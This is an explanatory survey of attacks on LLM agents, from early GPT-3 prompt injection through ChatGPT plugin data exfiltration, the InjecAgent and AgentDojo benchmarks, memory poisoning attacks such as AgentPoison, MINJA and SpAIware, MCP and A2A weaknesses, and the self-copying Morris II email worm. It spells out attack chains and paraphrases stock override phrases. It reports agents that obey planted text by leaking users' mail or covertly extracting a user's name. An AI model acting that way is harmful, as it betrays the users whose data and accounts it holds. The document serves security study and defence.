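# From prompt injection to protocol exploits: how attacks on LLM agents reached the tool and protocol layer

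## How agents use tools, memory and other agents, and where an attack can enter

A large language model (LLM) is a program that takes in text and produces a likely continuation of it, and on its own it can only produce text. An LLM agent is a larger program built around such a model. The model chooses an action, such as searching a mailbox or editing a file, other software carries it out, and the cycle repeats until the task is complete. An attacker who influences the model's text can therefore also influence what happens to files, accounts and money.

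The oldest attack of this kind is prompt injection, text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. The attacker can type the text in as a user (direct prompt injection) or leave it in an email, web page or document that the model will read later (indirect prompt injection). The term appeared in 2022. Since then, developers have connected agents to tools and to one another through shared standards, chiefly the Model Context Protocol (MCP), introduced in November 2024, and Agent2Agent (A2A), introduced in April 2025. Researchers have since found weaknesses in both the standards and the programs that use them.

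### One request, step by step

When a user asks an office assistant to summarise their new emails and book the meeting, the request enters the model's context window, which is all the text, from any source, that the model reads before it produces its next output. The window already contains the developer's standing instructions and a list of tools, each described in ordinary language. The model responds with a tool call, a short structured message that names a tool and the values to pass to it, such as the mail search and "unread since yesterday". *How tool use works*, Anthropic's guide for developers who build on its Claude models, explains that the model only writes the request, and ordinary code runs it and adds the result to the conversation.

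The tool returns the text of four emails. The assistant's software adds them to the window, and the model reads the whole window again. One email, from a colleague, proposes Thursday at three. The model writes a second call, to the calendar, and a confirmation comes back, also as text. On the next pass the model writes its summary and requests no tool, which ends the loop. Anthropic describes the same stopping rule for its own agent software, where a quick question takes two or three passes and a complex job can chain dozens of tool calls.

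The model itself retains nothing from this exchange. For the assistant to remember that the colleague likes Thursdays, its software has to write a note to a file or database and paste that note into the context window of a later session. These saved notes are the agent's memory. If an attacker has influenced a note, the software can paste it into a later session weeks after the user deleted the email behind it.

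By the last pass, the context window contains text from the developer, the tool makers, the user, everyone who sent an email, and anyone whose words were saved to memory. Of these, only the developer and the user should give the agent instructions.

### Why instructions and data end up in one stream

Older software had a version of this problem, which programmers solved with parameterised queries. A website that looks up customers by surname sends its database a query in the language SQL. If the programmer pastes the visitor's input directly into the query, a visitor can type a fragment of SQL instead of a surname, and the database will execute it. With a parameterised query, the programmer sends the command with a blank in it and supplies the surname separately. The database never treats the surname as part of the command, so if a visitor types SQL, the database searches for a customer with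 that text as a surname and finds no match.

An LLM has no separate slot for data, as a parameterised SQL query does. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 piece by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, traces this difference to how the models work. A model receives one sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and predicts the next token from all of them. In his example, a recruiter's system asks a model to score a CV in which the candidate has hidden a line telling the model to approve it. That line has the same standing in the sequence as the recruiter's request. Developers can put markers around the CV, or train the model to give the recruiter's words priority. These measures help, but the markers are also tokens, and they work only to the extent that the model has learned to respect them. David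 C concludes that prompt injection may never have a complete cure like the one for SQL injection. His argument is based on the design of current models and doesn't establish how often an attack succeeds against a particular system, which has to be measured.

He suggests treating the LLM as a confused deputy, a program that an attacker tricks into using its legitimate authority on the attacker's behalf. Hardy's 1988 essay *The Confused Deputy* describes a compiler at the timesharing company Tymshare. The compiler had permission to write in its own directory so that it could store usage statistics there. The company's billing file was in the same directory. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and one user named the billing file. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the billing data was lost. The user had no authority to write to that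 file, but the compiler had no way to tell the system on whose behalf it was writing.

The office assistant is in a similar position. Its user authorised it to read and send mail, and a stranger's email can exploit that authority. Hardy's remedy was the capability, a token that both identifies a file and grants permission to use it. The compiler would hold one for its statistics file and receive another from the user for the debugging output, and neither would work in place of the other. This works because the programmer knows which lines of code act for the compiler and which act for the user. An LLM's tool call, however, carries no record of which sentence in the context window prompted it. David C therefore describes LLMs as "inherently confusable" and advises designers to assume that a successful injection can do whatever the attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools.

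### The Model Context Protocol

MCP standardises the connection between an AI application and its tools. Connecting five applications to twenty tools would otherwise take a hundred separate connectors, but with a common standard each of the twenty-five programs only has to support it once. *A2ABREAK* (Lotfi, Rahman and colleagues, 2026), a security analysis mainly of A2A, describes this as the step from N×M integrations to N+M. MCP was adopted quickly. By July 2026, when the fifth version of the specification changed sessions and authorisation, monthly downloads of its developer kits had passed 400 million, according to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026).

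The host is the AI application, in this case the office assistant. A server is a program, such as a mail or calendar server, that can offer tools (functions the model can call), resources (data such as the contents of a file) and prompts (reusable templates for working with the model). The client is a connector inside the host that deals with exactly one server, so a host with six servers runs six clients. The Model Context Protocol (2026) overview also distinguishes local servers, which run on the user's own machine, from remote servers, which run on someone else's.

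To get a server's list of tools, the client sends a `tools/list` request. The server returns each tool's name, a description of what it does, and a schema of the inputs it expects. The host merges the lists from all its servers into one registry and shows the tools to the model. When the model picks a tool, the client sends `tools/call` with the tool's name and input values, the server runs the tool, and the result goes into the conversation. If a server later changes its tools, it can notify clients that have subscribed to changes. The host then typically fetches the new list and updates what the model sees, even in the middle of a conversation.

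Text from a server reaches the model in tool descriptions, before any tool has run, and in tool results afterwards. An attacker who controls the server can write both, while one who can only send an email can write part of a result if a tool reads that email.

How much a person sees of this depends on the host. Protocol specifications use MUST for binding requirements, SHOULD for recommendations and MAY for options. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), a page of the official specification, describes tools as "model-controlled", meaning the model can find and invoke them by itself. The page says that a human SHOULD be able to refuse a call, so a host that runs every call without asking goes against a recommendation but breaks no binding rule.

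Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) separates servers by specifying that a server should not be able to read the whole conversation or see into other servers. The host keeps the full history and controls anything that passes between servers. The same page also makes the host responsible for combining context from all its clients, which weakens the separation. A weather server cannot open the user's mail, but its output can be in the same context window as the mail tools, and the model reading that output can call those tools.

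### Agent2Agent and its relatives

A2A lets agents communicate with other agents. Google introduced it in April 2025, and version 1.0 dates from March 2026. Axios' *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home* (2026) reported that it moved in August 2026 to the Agentic AI Foundation, which also oversees MCP. An assistant might use the two protocols together, with MCP to read the calendar and A2A to ask a travel company's agent for a train to the meeting.

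That request begins with the Agent Card, a document in which the travel agent states its own identity, skills, address and login requirements. The assistant, as client agent, fetches the card, usually from a fixed location on the company's website, logs in by a listed method, and sends a message. The remote agent may answer at once or, for longer work, open a task with an identifier and a state. *A2A v1.0*, a developer guide (Ghumare, 2026), lists the states: a task can be submitted or working, can pause for more input or a fresh login, and ends as completed, failed, canceled or rejected. The product, such as an itinerary, comes back as an artifact. In this kind of delegation, the assistant hands over a goal and some data, and the remote agent decides how to proceed, perhaps by calling MCP servers of its own or delegating part of the work to a third agent.

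A2A hides a remote agent's tools, memory and plans from the client, so competing companies can cooperate without showing each other how their agents work. Lotfi and colleagues consider this the main difference in trust between A2A and MCP, because they regard MCP servers as subordinate programs under the host's full control. That seems to overstate the host's control over remote MCP servers. The host controls what it sends to such a server and what it does with the reply, but the server's code runs on another organisation's machine. The Agent Card is a weak point more specific to A2A, because each agent writes its own card and signing it is optional. Even a valid signature proves only who issued the card. Proving that an agent has the skills it advertises would require attestation, which is cryptographic or third-party proof that a stated identity or capability is true.

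Two other standards appear often in the research. The Agent Network Protocol (ANP) lets agents in different organisations find, authenticate and call one another without a central authority. It uses agent descriptions tied to decentralised identifiers, which are identities that others can check against a public key (*Agent Network Protocol Technical White Paper*, 2025). IBM Research launched the Agent Communication Protocol (ACP) in March 2025 for messages between independent agents, and ACP joined forces with A2A that August (Blair and Segal, *ACP Joins Forces with A2A*, 2025).

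These initials are ambiguous. *AgentRFC* (Zheng and Zhang, 2026), a study of security across several agent protocols, expands ANP as Agent Negotiation Protocol. It also uses ACP for both the Agent Communication Protocol and the Agent Client Protocol, which connects code editors to coding agents. A finding about "ACP" may therefore not be about IBM's standard.

### Three levels of weakness

An attack on an agent can exploit the model's behaviour, a fault in one program, or a gap in the rules that all the programs follow. The distinction matters mostly because it determines who can fix the problem.

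| Level | One-line example | Who can act on it |
|---|---|---|
| Model behaviour | The assistant reads an email that asks for the user's invoices, and sends them. | Model developers can make this rarer; application builders can limit the tools. |
| Implementation flaw | A mail server passes a search term straight to the operating system, which runs it as a command. | The server's maintainers, with a patch. |
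| Specification-level weakness | An agent advertises a skill it lacks, and collects confidential tasks without breaking any rule. | The protocol's maintainers, by changing the standard. |

Lotfi and colleagues count a weakness as specification-level only if the attack still succeeds when every party follows all the MUST and SHOULD rules and turns on every optional safeguard. Zheng and Zhang call a weakness a specification failure when a requirement is missing or too weak, and an implementation failure when the software permits something the specification forbids. A gap that a recommended but non-binding rule would close can therefore count as a specification failure for Zheng and Zhang but not for Lotfi and colleagues, so the two papers' totals measure different things.

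Some cases involve the implementation, the specification and the model at once. The MCP specification states that servers MUST sanitise the output of their tools, meaning remove anything harmful, but it does so in a single line that gives no method. Zheng and Zhang found that the reference software kit did no sanitising, which by their definition is an implementation failure. But it is hard to say what a compliant kit would do. A program can strip executable code out of a web page by looking for its syntax, but a hostile sentence has no special syntax, and as David C points out about filters for known phrases, there are endless ways to reword it. The outcome also depends on the model, because the sentence does harm only if the model obeys it.

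### Attack success rate

Researchers usually report an attack's strength as its attack success rate, the share of test attempts that achieve the attacker's goal. If a planted email gets an agent to leak a file in 30 of 200 trials, the rate is 15%.

Attack success rates from different studies are rarely comparable. *From Prompt Injections to Protocol Exploits* (Ferrag, Tihanyi and colleagues, 2025), a survey of threats to agents, lists rates from eight studies in one table. The lowest is at least 50%, for indirect prompt injection that adapts to defences, and the highest is 100%, for a composite backdoor. These rates alone don't show which attack is more dangerous. A backdoor is a hidden trigger planted in advance, which requires access that most attackers lack, whereas indirect injection requires only the ability to put text where an agent will read it, and it reached its rate despite defences.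 Other rows in the table measure jailbreaks, which aim to get forbidden content out of a model and need not involve tools.

Studies that test the same type of attack can also count successes differently. One may count a success when the model writes the harmful tool call, another only when the stolen data reaches the attacker. The number of attempts matters even more. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and attempts are independent, then at least one of *k* attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. At *p* = 5%, twenty attempts give the attacker a 64% chance, so a study could accurately report either 5% or 64% for the same system. Real attempts are seldom independent, and an attacker who learns from each refusal may succeed more often than the formula predicts.

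Low failure rates need as much caution as high ones. An agent that made no mistakes in 50 trials could still have a true failure rate of nearly 6%, at the usual 95% confidence level. A less capable model can also score well because it is unable to complete the attacker's task, just as it is unable to complete the user's. The most informative comparisons change only the model or the defence, keep the tasks, attacks and definition of success the same, and report how much ordinary work the agent still completes.

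## 2022 to 2024: instructions hidden in what an assistant reads

### Direct injection

In September 2022 Riley Goodside posted experiments with GPT-3, an OpenAI language model. He asked it to translate a sentence into French, but the sentence contained an instruction to ignore the translation request and print a taunt. GPT-3 printed the taunt, and did so again after Goodside added a warning that the text might contain directions meant to trick it. He then proposed putting the untrusted text inside quotation marks in a fixed format, but Brian Mastenbrook soon found a way around that.

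The software developer Simon Willison named the problem in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (2022), the day after Goodside's first post. Developers were already building products on GPT-3 by joining a prewritten prompt to whatever the user typed, so any user could try to replace the developer's instructions. Willison also got GPT-3 to reveal the text of a translation prompt, and a startup might regard its prompt as its main asset. That week, a recruitment startup released a Twitter bot that used GPT-3 to answer posts about remote work. Twitter users got it to reveal its instructions and to threaten to overthrow the president if he did not support remote work.

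Willison named prompt injection after SQL injection and hoped for a similar cure, in which developers would pass instructions and data to the model as separate parameters. A reader, Niel Thiart, pointed out that OpenAI already offered a model with separate fields for the instruction and the input. Injected text in the input field still worked. Both attacks arise when a developer joins trusted and untrusted text, but the analogy does not extend to the remedy. By April 2023 Willison considered separating the parameters extremely difficult, if not impossible, with current models, much as David C would argue in 2025.

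Using a second model as a guard had a similar weakness. Willison cites an example by Marco Buono in which the hostile text contained an order for the translator, followed by a request that any injection detector report that nothing happened, and the detector did so.

An injected prompt may work on one attempt and fail on the next, unlike a fragment of SQL, which will keep working on the same program if it works once. Perez and Ribeiro (2022) therefore measured success rates in *Ignore Previous Prompt*. They took 35 application prompts from OpenAI's examples page and added hostile user input to each, meant either to make the model print a chosen string or to make it reveal the application's prompt. They called the first goal hijacking and the second prompt leaking. Against text-davinci-002, a newer version of GPT-3, goal hijacking succeeded 58.6% of the time and prompt leaking 23.6%.

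Small changes in wording had large effects. A plain request to print the prompt worked 2.9% of the time, while a request to spell-check it worked 23.6% of the time. Goal hijacking succeeded only 13.8% of the time against text-ada-001, the smallest model tested. Perez and Ribeiro concluded that more capable models are more vulnerable, though the weakest may have been bad at following any instructions.

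In all these cases the attacker was also the user, and the output went back to them. The victim was usually the developer, who was embarrassed or had a secret prompt exposed.

### Indirect injection

*Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) showed that an attacker could use indirect injection to attack other people's assistants without access to the application. The attacker puts text where the application will retrieve it when a user asks an ordinary question. If the model follows that text, the attacker can influence both the answer and any tool the application can call.

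An attacker can plant the text on a website, perhaps one they have pushed up the search rankings, or send it by email. They can also trick users into pasting it in themselves. To keep the text inconspicuous, the attacker can plant only a short instruction that makes the model fetch a longer one from elsewhere.

Greshake and colleagues attacked three kinds of application. The first was a chat program they built on OpenAI's text-davinci-003 and GPT-4, with tools for searching, opening web addresses, reading and sending email, reading an address book and saving notes. The second was Bing Chat, Microsoft's search assistant, which ran on GPT-4. The third was GitHub Copilot, which suggests code as a programmer types. To attack Bing Chat without putting anything on the public web, they used a sidebar in Microsoft's Edge browser that let the assistant read whatever page was open. They opened a file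 they had written, with instructions in an HTML comment, which a browser does not display.

One set of planted instructions told Bing Chat to find out the user's real name and get it to the attacker. A researcher posing as a journalist chatted about the weather, and the assistant asked about his work and whether he wrote under his own name. Once it had a name, it offered him a link to a supposedly exclusive online community, with the name encoded in the address. The instructions had called for persuasion that would not raise suspicion, without suggesting any of these tactics. In other tests, Bing Chat promoted a fake gift card, avoided *The New York Times* as a source, and denied that Einstein had won a Nobel Prize.

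At the time, Bing Chat ended a session when a user typed a known jailbreak, but not when the same kind of text came from a web page, apparently because Microsoft's filter checked only what the user typed. The attack on Copilot was less reliable. It worked in small examples but was much less effective in larger programs, where Copilot had more code to choose from when it filled the context window.

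Greshake and colleagues used their own chat program to test attacks that few products of the time made possible. In one test, the model saved part of the injection to its notes. After a reset, it followed the attacker's instructions again when the user asked it to read the notes. In another, an email made the assistant forward that email to everyone in the address book. In a third, the injection made the model check the attacker's server for new instructions before each answer. Persistence and self-copying became separate research topics from 2024. Greshake and colleagues also expected attackers to hide instructions in images and to spread injections from one agent to another. They tried the image attack on a small model, with limited success.

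These demonstrations show that the attacks were possible, but not how often they would succeed. Greshake and colleagues reported no success rates, because the outcome of a long conversation depends on what the user asks and how they respond. They did report that the first drafts of their prompts often worked, even with spelling mistakes. The evidence from Bing Chat is stronger than that from their own program, whose tools returned only content they had prepared.

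### ChatGPT plugins

OpenAI began supporting plugins in ChatGPT in March 2023. These were outside services that the model could call during a conversation, for example to search for flights or open a web page. A user could enable several at once, and they shared the same conversation. Text that one plugin fetched from a stranger's website could therefore influence what ChatGPT did with another plugin that had access to the user's accounts.

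The security researcher Johann Rehberger demonstrated this in May 2023. Willison's *Let ChatGPT visit a website and have your email stolen* describes the attack. ChatGPT used the WebPilot plugin to fetch a web page that contained instructions, and it followed them. It called Zapier, a plugin that connects to other services, and retrieved the latest email from the user's Gmail account. It then summarised the email in 20 words, encoded the summary and added it to the end of a web address. WebPilot opened that address, which sent the summary to the attacker's server. The attack didn't require a bug in either plugin, since both worked as their makers intended.

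Rehberger called the technique cross-plugin request forgery, after cross-site request forgery, an older web attack in which a hostile page makes a visitor's browser send a request to another site where the visitor is logged in. In the older attack, the attacker can trigger an action, such as a payment, but normally cannot read the reply. In *OpenAI Removes the "Chat with Code" Plugin From Store*, on his blog Embrace the Red, Rehberger explains that requests that only read data were also dangerous with ChatGPT, because it received the reply and had several ways of passing it to the attacker.

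One of those ways was an image link. ChatGPT could display an image from any web address in its answer. Injected text could make the model write an image address on the attacker's server, with part of the conversation added to the end. When the user's software requested that address to display the image, the server received the added text. The user did not have to click anything. In *ChatGPT Plugins*, Rehberger used this method to extract a made-up secret from earlier in a chat. He also showed a web page causing ChatGPT to search for flights through the Expedia plugin. Asking for approval before every plugin call would not have prevented the image leak, because it occurred when ChatGPT displayed its answer.

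OpenAI made it a violation of its store policy for a plugin to act without the user's confirmation, and it removed a plugin called Chat with Code. According to Embrace the Red's *Advanced Data Exfiltration Techniques with ChatGPT*, OpenAI enforced the policy inconsistently. Rehberger wanted the protection built into ChatGPT so that it would not depend on each plugin's developer. In one of his demonstrations, the injected text told ChatGPT that it did not need to ask the user for confirmation. Such text can defeat a safeguard that consists only of an instruction to the model, but not software that blocks the call until the user presses a button.

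### Hostile plugins

Rehberger's attacks used legitimate plugins that passed on a stranger's text, but a plugin's developer could also be the attacker. In *LLM Platform Security* (2023), Iqbal, Kohno and Roesner studied this possibility using the 268 plugins that OpenAI's store offered on 6 June 2023 and a few later ones. They compared each plugin's documentation with a list of possible attacks and installed the plugins that looked risky.

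Each plugin had one description for the user and one for the model, and the two could differ. As soon as a user enabled a plugin, ChatGPT loaded the model's description into the context window. AMZPRO, a plugin for writing Amazon product listings, had a description that told the model always to reply in English. Iqbal and colleagues enabled the plugin and, without using it, asked ChatGPT a question in Urdu. ChatGPT answered in English and continued to do so for the rest of the session. The instruction was harmless, but a malicious developer could have used the same field to give the model harmful ones.

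Other descriptions diverted requests from competitors. Expedia's description included an instruction to use its plugin for any travel query, and ChatGPT followed it without asking the user, even though two other travel plugins were enabled. A shopping plugin called Lexi Shopper had the word "Amazon" in its description and received requests from users who had asked ChatGPT not to use any third-party service. The store also contained two plugins named Upskillr with identical code, hosted by different developers.

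The researchers found 6 plugins with some ability to take over the ChatGPT session, 12 that could capture requests meant for another plugin, and 14 that could capture requests on a whole topic. The largest groups could manipulate users (37) or collect excessive data about them (35). These figures count risky capabilities, not attacks. Some plugins may have had bugs or aggressive marketing, and Iqbal and colleagues did not claim that their developers were malicious.

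Iqbal and colleagues also warned that a developer could get a plugin approved and change its description afterwards. OpenAI's stated policy was to remove plugins that changed, but the plugins ran on their developers' servers, where OpenAI could not review each update. They suggested that platforms host the plugin code themselves, limit each plugin's permissions and isolate plugins from one another. OpenAI replied that the issues posed no security risk to the platform.

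MCP servers also write the descriptions of their own tools, and in 2025 researchers found much the same weaknesses there. They used "tool poisoning" for instructions hidden in a tool's definition and "rug pull" for a change to the definition after the user has approved the tool.

### InjecAgent

By 2024 researchers had demonstrated indirect injection many times but had rarely measured it on agents. *InjecAgent* (Zhan, Liang and colleagues, 2024) combined 17 user requests with 62 attacker instructions to make 1,054 test cases. In one case, a user asks for reviews of a dentist, and one review is an instruction to book an appointment. Thirty of the attacker instructions would cause harm directly, for example by transferring money or unlocking a front door. The other 32 would have the agent collect private data and email it to the attacker.

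Each test case assumes that the agent has already called the right tool, gives it a result containing the attacker's instruction, and checks what it does next. In data theft cases, if the agent requests the private data, GPT-4 makes up the tool's reply, and the test checks whether the agent sends it on. Zhan and colleagues left out responses they could not classify, such as those in the wrong format, so a malfunctioning agent gets no credit for resisting attacks.

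An agent built on GPT-4 with a general-purpose prompt followed the attacker's instructions in 23.6% of cases. The rate rose to 47.0% when each instruction began with a stock sentence telling the model to disregard everything before it. A version of GPT-4 that OpenAI had trained specifically to call tools followed the instructions in 6.6% of cases without that sentence and 7.1% with it. Llama2-70B, an open model from Meta, followed them in 86.9% of cases without it.

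Claude-2 was the only prompted agent in the main comparison whose attack success rate fell when the researchers added the attack sentence, from 11.4% to 3.4%. They suggested that a familiar attack phrase can make a model more cautious as well as override its instructions. In the data-theft cases, agents were most likely to refuse at the first step, when told to retrieve the private data. The prompted GPT-4 agent requested the data in about a third of cases, but once it had the data, it sent it to the attacker 97.7% of the time.

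Attacks also succeeded more often in fields that can hold almost anything, such as the body of a tweet, than in narrow ones, such as the name of a calendar event. Zhan and colleagues thought this was because an instruction stands out less in free text. They did not test this fully, because the attacker's instruction filled the whole field in their cases. A real attacker could place it in the middle of a plausible review.

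### AgentDojo

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tests agents on whole jobs, some needing up to 18 tool calls. It simulates an office workspace, a Slack account, a bank and a travel agency, with 97 user tasks and 27 attacker goals. Pairing every task with every goal in the same setting gives 629 security cases. The agent has to choose its own tools, and it finds the planted text only when a tool returns it.

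After each run, ordinary code checks the simulated accounts to see whether, for example, the agent sent an email or moved money. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a language model as the judge because an injection that fooled the agent might also fool the judge. They recorded how many user tasks the agent completed with and without an attack, and how often the attacker reached the goal. The main attack was a note, supposedly from the user, that asked the agent to do another job first. The table gives their results for seven of the ten models.

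| Model (2024) | User tasks completed, no attack | Attacker's goal reached |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 78.2% | 33.9% |
| GPT-4o | 69.0% | 47.7% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 66.6% | 11.3% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 63.4% | 28.6% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45.6% | 25.6% |
| Llama 3 70B | 34.5% | 20.0% |
| Command-R+ | 25.4% | 1.0% |

More capable models tended to be easier to attack. Attacks almost never succeeded against Command-R+, but it also failed three quarters of its ordinary user tasks. Capability does not fully explain the differences, since Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo completed similar shares of the user tasks, yet attacks succeeded two and a half times as often against GPT-4 Turbo. The paper's introduction states that attacks succeed against the best agents in less than 25% of cases, which does not match the results for GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

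The choice of attack made a bigger difference than the choice of model. Three simpler prompts, including the one from InjecAgent, succeeded against GPT-4o only 4% to 6% of the time. An attacker who could pick the best of the four prompts for each case would have succeeded in 57.6% of cases. Addressing the note to the wrong user or the wrong model cut its success rate by about half. Results also varied by setting. The rate was 92% in the Slack tasks, where the attacker controlled much of the text that the tools returned. An AgentDojo score therefore measures how well a model or defence resists a particular attack, and a more skilful attacker may do better.

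### What both tests assume about the attacker

In InjecAgent and AgentDojo, the attacker can write only in the results that tools return. The user is honest, the tools work as described, and their definitions contain no hidden instructions. AgentDojo puts every tool's documentation in the agent's prompt, but the researchers wrote that documentation. Neither test would have detected a plugin like AMZPRO, whose instruction entered the context window before any tool had run, so an agent could resist every attack in both and still obey a hostile tool description.

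Both also start each case without any context from earlier ones. Debenedetti and colleagues noted that a user might give an agent several tasks in a row without clearing its context. An injection could then tell the agent to wait for a task that requires the tools the attack needs. This would get around a defence they tested, in which the agent chose its tools before reading any outside text.

### AgentDojo in 2026

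Researchers were still using AgentDojo in mid-2026, on newer models. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) reports over 900 combinations of user task and attacker goal. It also describes a check in which the benchmark gives the agent the attacker's goal as an ordinary user request, which helps distinguish agents that resist an attack from those that are incapable of carrying it out. Because the set of cases has grown and the attacks have changed, scores from 2026 are not directly comparable with the 47.7% for GPT-4o.

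*The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) tests each of 13 models from six providers in all four AgentDojo settings and on two attack surfaces (places where hostile text can reach the agent), with the same scoring rules for both. The models differed substantially in how they behaved under attack, and the study uses those differences to examine whether a comparison of models on one surface still holds on the other. This matters to a buyer who chooses an agent for its low score against poisoned tool results, because an attacker may put the instructions somewhere else.

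## 2024 to 2026: planted text that stays in memory or copies itself

InjecAgent and AgentDojo start every case with an agent that has no history, but many products now give the agent information from earlier conversations. OpenAI introduced a memory feature for ChatGPT in February 2024 and extended it to free, Plus, Team and Enterprise users that September, according to The Hacker News' *Spyware via Memory Function* (2024).

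### How memory carries an injection forward

Some agents save facts and preferences, such as a user's wish for short answers. Others save records of finished tasks, including the request and the steps taken, and use them as examples for similar requests.

*MemoryDojo* (2026), a benchmark for attacks on memory, describes both kinds with two operations. After session *t*, the software updates the memory to *M*ₜ = *U*(*M*ₜ₋₁, *τ*ₜ), where *τ*ₜ is the session record and *U* is the system's extracting and merging. Before a session, the software retrieves *c*ₜ = *ρ*(*M*ₜ₋₁, *x*ₜ), the saved material that fits the new request *x*ₜ, and adds it to the context window. Because the session record includes what the tools returned, the update can keep an instruction from a web page read in session 3. The instruction can then return in session 10, when the page may no longer exist, looking like something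 the agent learned or the user asked for.

Software usually searches a large memory by similarity. An embedding model converts each saved text into a list of numbers, with similar lists for texts with similar meanings. The software converts each new request the same way and retrieves the few records closest to it. An attacker has to get text into the store, have it retrieved at the right moment, and have the model act on it. Studies often report a success rate for each stage, and the first is usually the highest.

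### AgentPoison: writing to the store

*AgentPoison* (Chen, Xiang and colleagues, 2024) gives the attacker the most access. The attacker can add a few records to the store, which is plausible if an outside company hosts it or if it draws on pages that anyone can edit. The attack works only if the user's later request contains a trigger, a short phrase the attacker chose. Otherwise, the agent behaves normally.

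The attacker finds the trigger phrase with a computer search that minimises *L*_uni + *λL*_cpt, where *λ* sets the balance between the two terms. The first term falls as the phrase moves requests further from ordinary ones in the embedding model's space, and the second falls as requests containing the phrase move closer together. A request with the trigger is then close to the planted records and almost nothing else. Two further conditions keep the phrase readable and make the model likely to take the attacker's chosen action. The search uses the internals of an embedding model, but phrases found with one model often worked with others.

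Chen and colleagues attacked three research agents. They planted 20 records among 23,000 in a driving agent, 4 among 10,000 in a question-answering agent and 2 among about 700 in a medical records agent. On average, 81.2% of triggered requests retrieved only planted records, and 62.6% ended in the harm the attacker wanted, such as a collision. The success rate of over 80% in the abstract matches the retrieval figure, not the rate of harm. The abstract also puts the share of poisoned records below 0.1%, but it was nearly 0.3% in the medical agent.

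### MINJA: asking ordinary questions

*Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes MINJA, an attack by someone who can only use the agent as a customer would. The attacker cannot edit the memory store directly or add a trigger to anyone's request. The attack works if the agent keeps one memory for all its users.

Suppose the attacker wants questions about patient A to return the prescriptions of patient B. They ask an ordinary question about A and append a claim that A's data is now under B's name. The agent accepts this, writes a first reasoning step that links A to B (the bridging step), and looks up B. Its software saves the question and the reasoning. The attacker then repeats the question, shortening the claim each time. The agent retrieves its earlier records as examples and still links A to B. By the last round, the saved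 question looks normal. When someone else asks about patient A, the software retrieves these records and the agent imitates them.

Dong and colleagues tested a medical agent, a shopping agent and a question-answering agent. The agents produced the malicious reasoning for 98.2% of the attacker's queries and, on average, for 76.8% of the victims' later queries. The rate for victims' queries ranged from 57.0% in attacks that swapped patients to 98.9% in attacks that swapped products on a GPT-4o shopping agent.

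The memory stores were small. Each began with at most four records, and the main tests mixed the attack with only 30 or 50 ordinary queries. In another test on three patient pairs, raising the number of ordinary queries from 25 to 100 cut the success rate from 68.9% to 31.1%. The increase barely affected the shopping agent. A hospital's system would hold far more than 100 records, so the patient result may not apply there.

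The reliance on shared memory is a bigger limitation. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) calls the attackers in this line of work impractical because they need access either to the store or to the agent, which would require the user's credentials. Dong and colleagues reply that an attacker can hijack an account if each user has a separate memory. Hijacking an account is possible, but it is a different and harder attack than asking a few questions.

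### ChatGPT: getting the user to open a page

Embrace The Red's *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)* describes how Johann Rehberger, who had demonstrated the plugin attacks of 2023, attacked a deployed product, the ChatGPT app for macOS. He needed neither an account nor a shared store. When the user had ChatGPT read a hostile website or document, instructions in it made ChatGPT call its own memory tool and save an instruction to add an image from the attacker's server to every answer, with the conversation encoded in the image's address. ChatGPT loaded its memories into each new conversation, so the app kept sending the attacker both the user's messages and ChatGPT's replies.

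OpenAI had added a check on image addresses to the web version in December 2023, but the check ran in the user's app, and the new macOS app shipped without effective protection. When Rehberger reported in May 2024 that a website could plant false memories, OpenAI closed the report as a model safety issue, not a security one. He sent a full demonstration of the data theft in June, and OpenAI fixed the app in September. The fix blocked the leak through images, but websites could still write to memory.

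Rehberger showed one working chain and gave no success rate. The security company Radware later reported a similar attack, *ZombieAgent*, in which a file that the user shares plants an instruction in ChatGPT's memory. ChatGPT then leaks data before it answers each new question.

### Memory poisoning in 2026

The first large set of attempts outside research came from marketing. Microsoft (2026) examined links to AI assistants in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 distinct prompts, from 31 real businesses, designed to plant a recommendation in an assistant's memory. Most were behind a button labelled "Summarize with AI". Clicking it opened the user's assistant with a prefilled prompt that asked for a summary and told the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source. Some of the code came from a free package that its makers promoted as a way to build a presence in AI memory.

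These are counts of attempts. Microsoft did not report how many assistants saved the recommendation or changed their advice, and it could no longer reproduce some behaviours that others had reported. Still, some of the businesses were in health and financial services, where a biased recommendation could do real damage.

Researchers meanwhile moved towards studying attackers who control only a page or document. *Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) used such material to make assistants save an invented fact about the user. This worked in up to 99.8% of attempts with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 95% with Kimi-K2.6. According to Digital Trends' *Hidden prompts can secretly rewrite an AI's memory*, researchers at New Mexico State University planted memories about 98% of the time with another attack, GhostWriter, and the agents later acted on them about 60% of the time.

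Some memory systems save only selected information. *MemPoison* (2026), a paper on planting backdoors, found that earlier attacks fail against these systems because the attacks were designed for simpler stores. It presents a new attack designed to survive the selection (another 2026 paper has the same title but a different topic). An invented preference may get through more easily, since these systems are meant to save preferences.

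### Morris II: an email that copies itself

An injection that persists in the memory of one user's agent can also spread if that agent's output becomes another agent's input. In 2023, Greshake and colleagues made an assistant forward a hostile email to everyone in an address book. In *Here Comes The AI Worm*, Cohen, Bitton and Nassi (2024) showed that such an email could spread through ordinary replies. They named their worm Morris II, after the internet worm of 1988.

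The email contains text meant to override the model's instructions, an order to copy the whole text into the output, and a malicious task, which is to list private information from other emails. The victim's assistant stores the email automatically. When the victim later drafts a message on a related subject, the assistant retrieves the email as background, and the model writes a draft that includes the private information and the copied instructions. Once the victim sends the draft, the recipient's assistant stores the worm too. The stolen information goes to the victim's correspondents, not the attacker.

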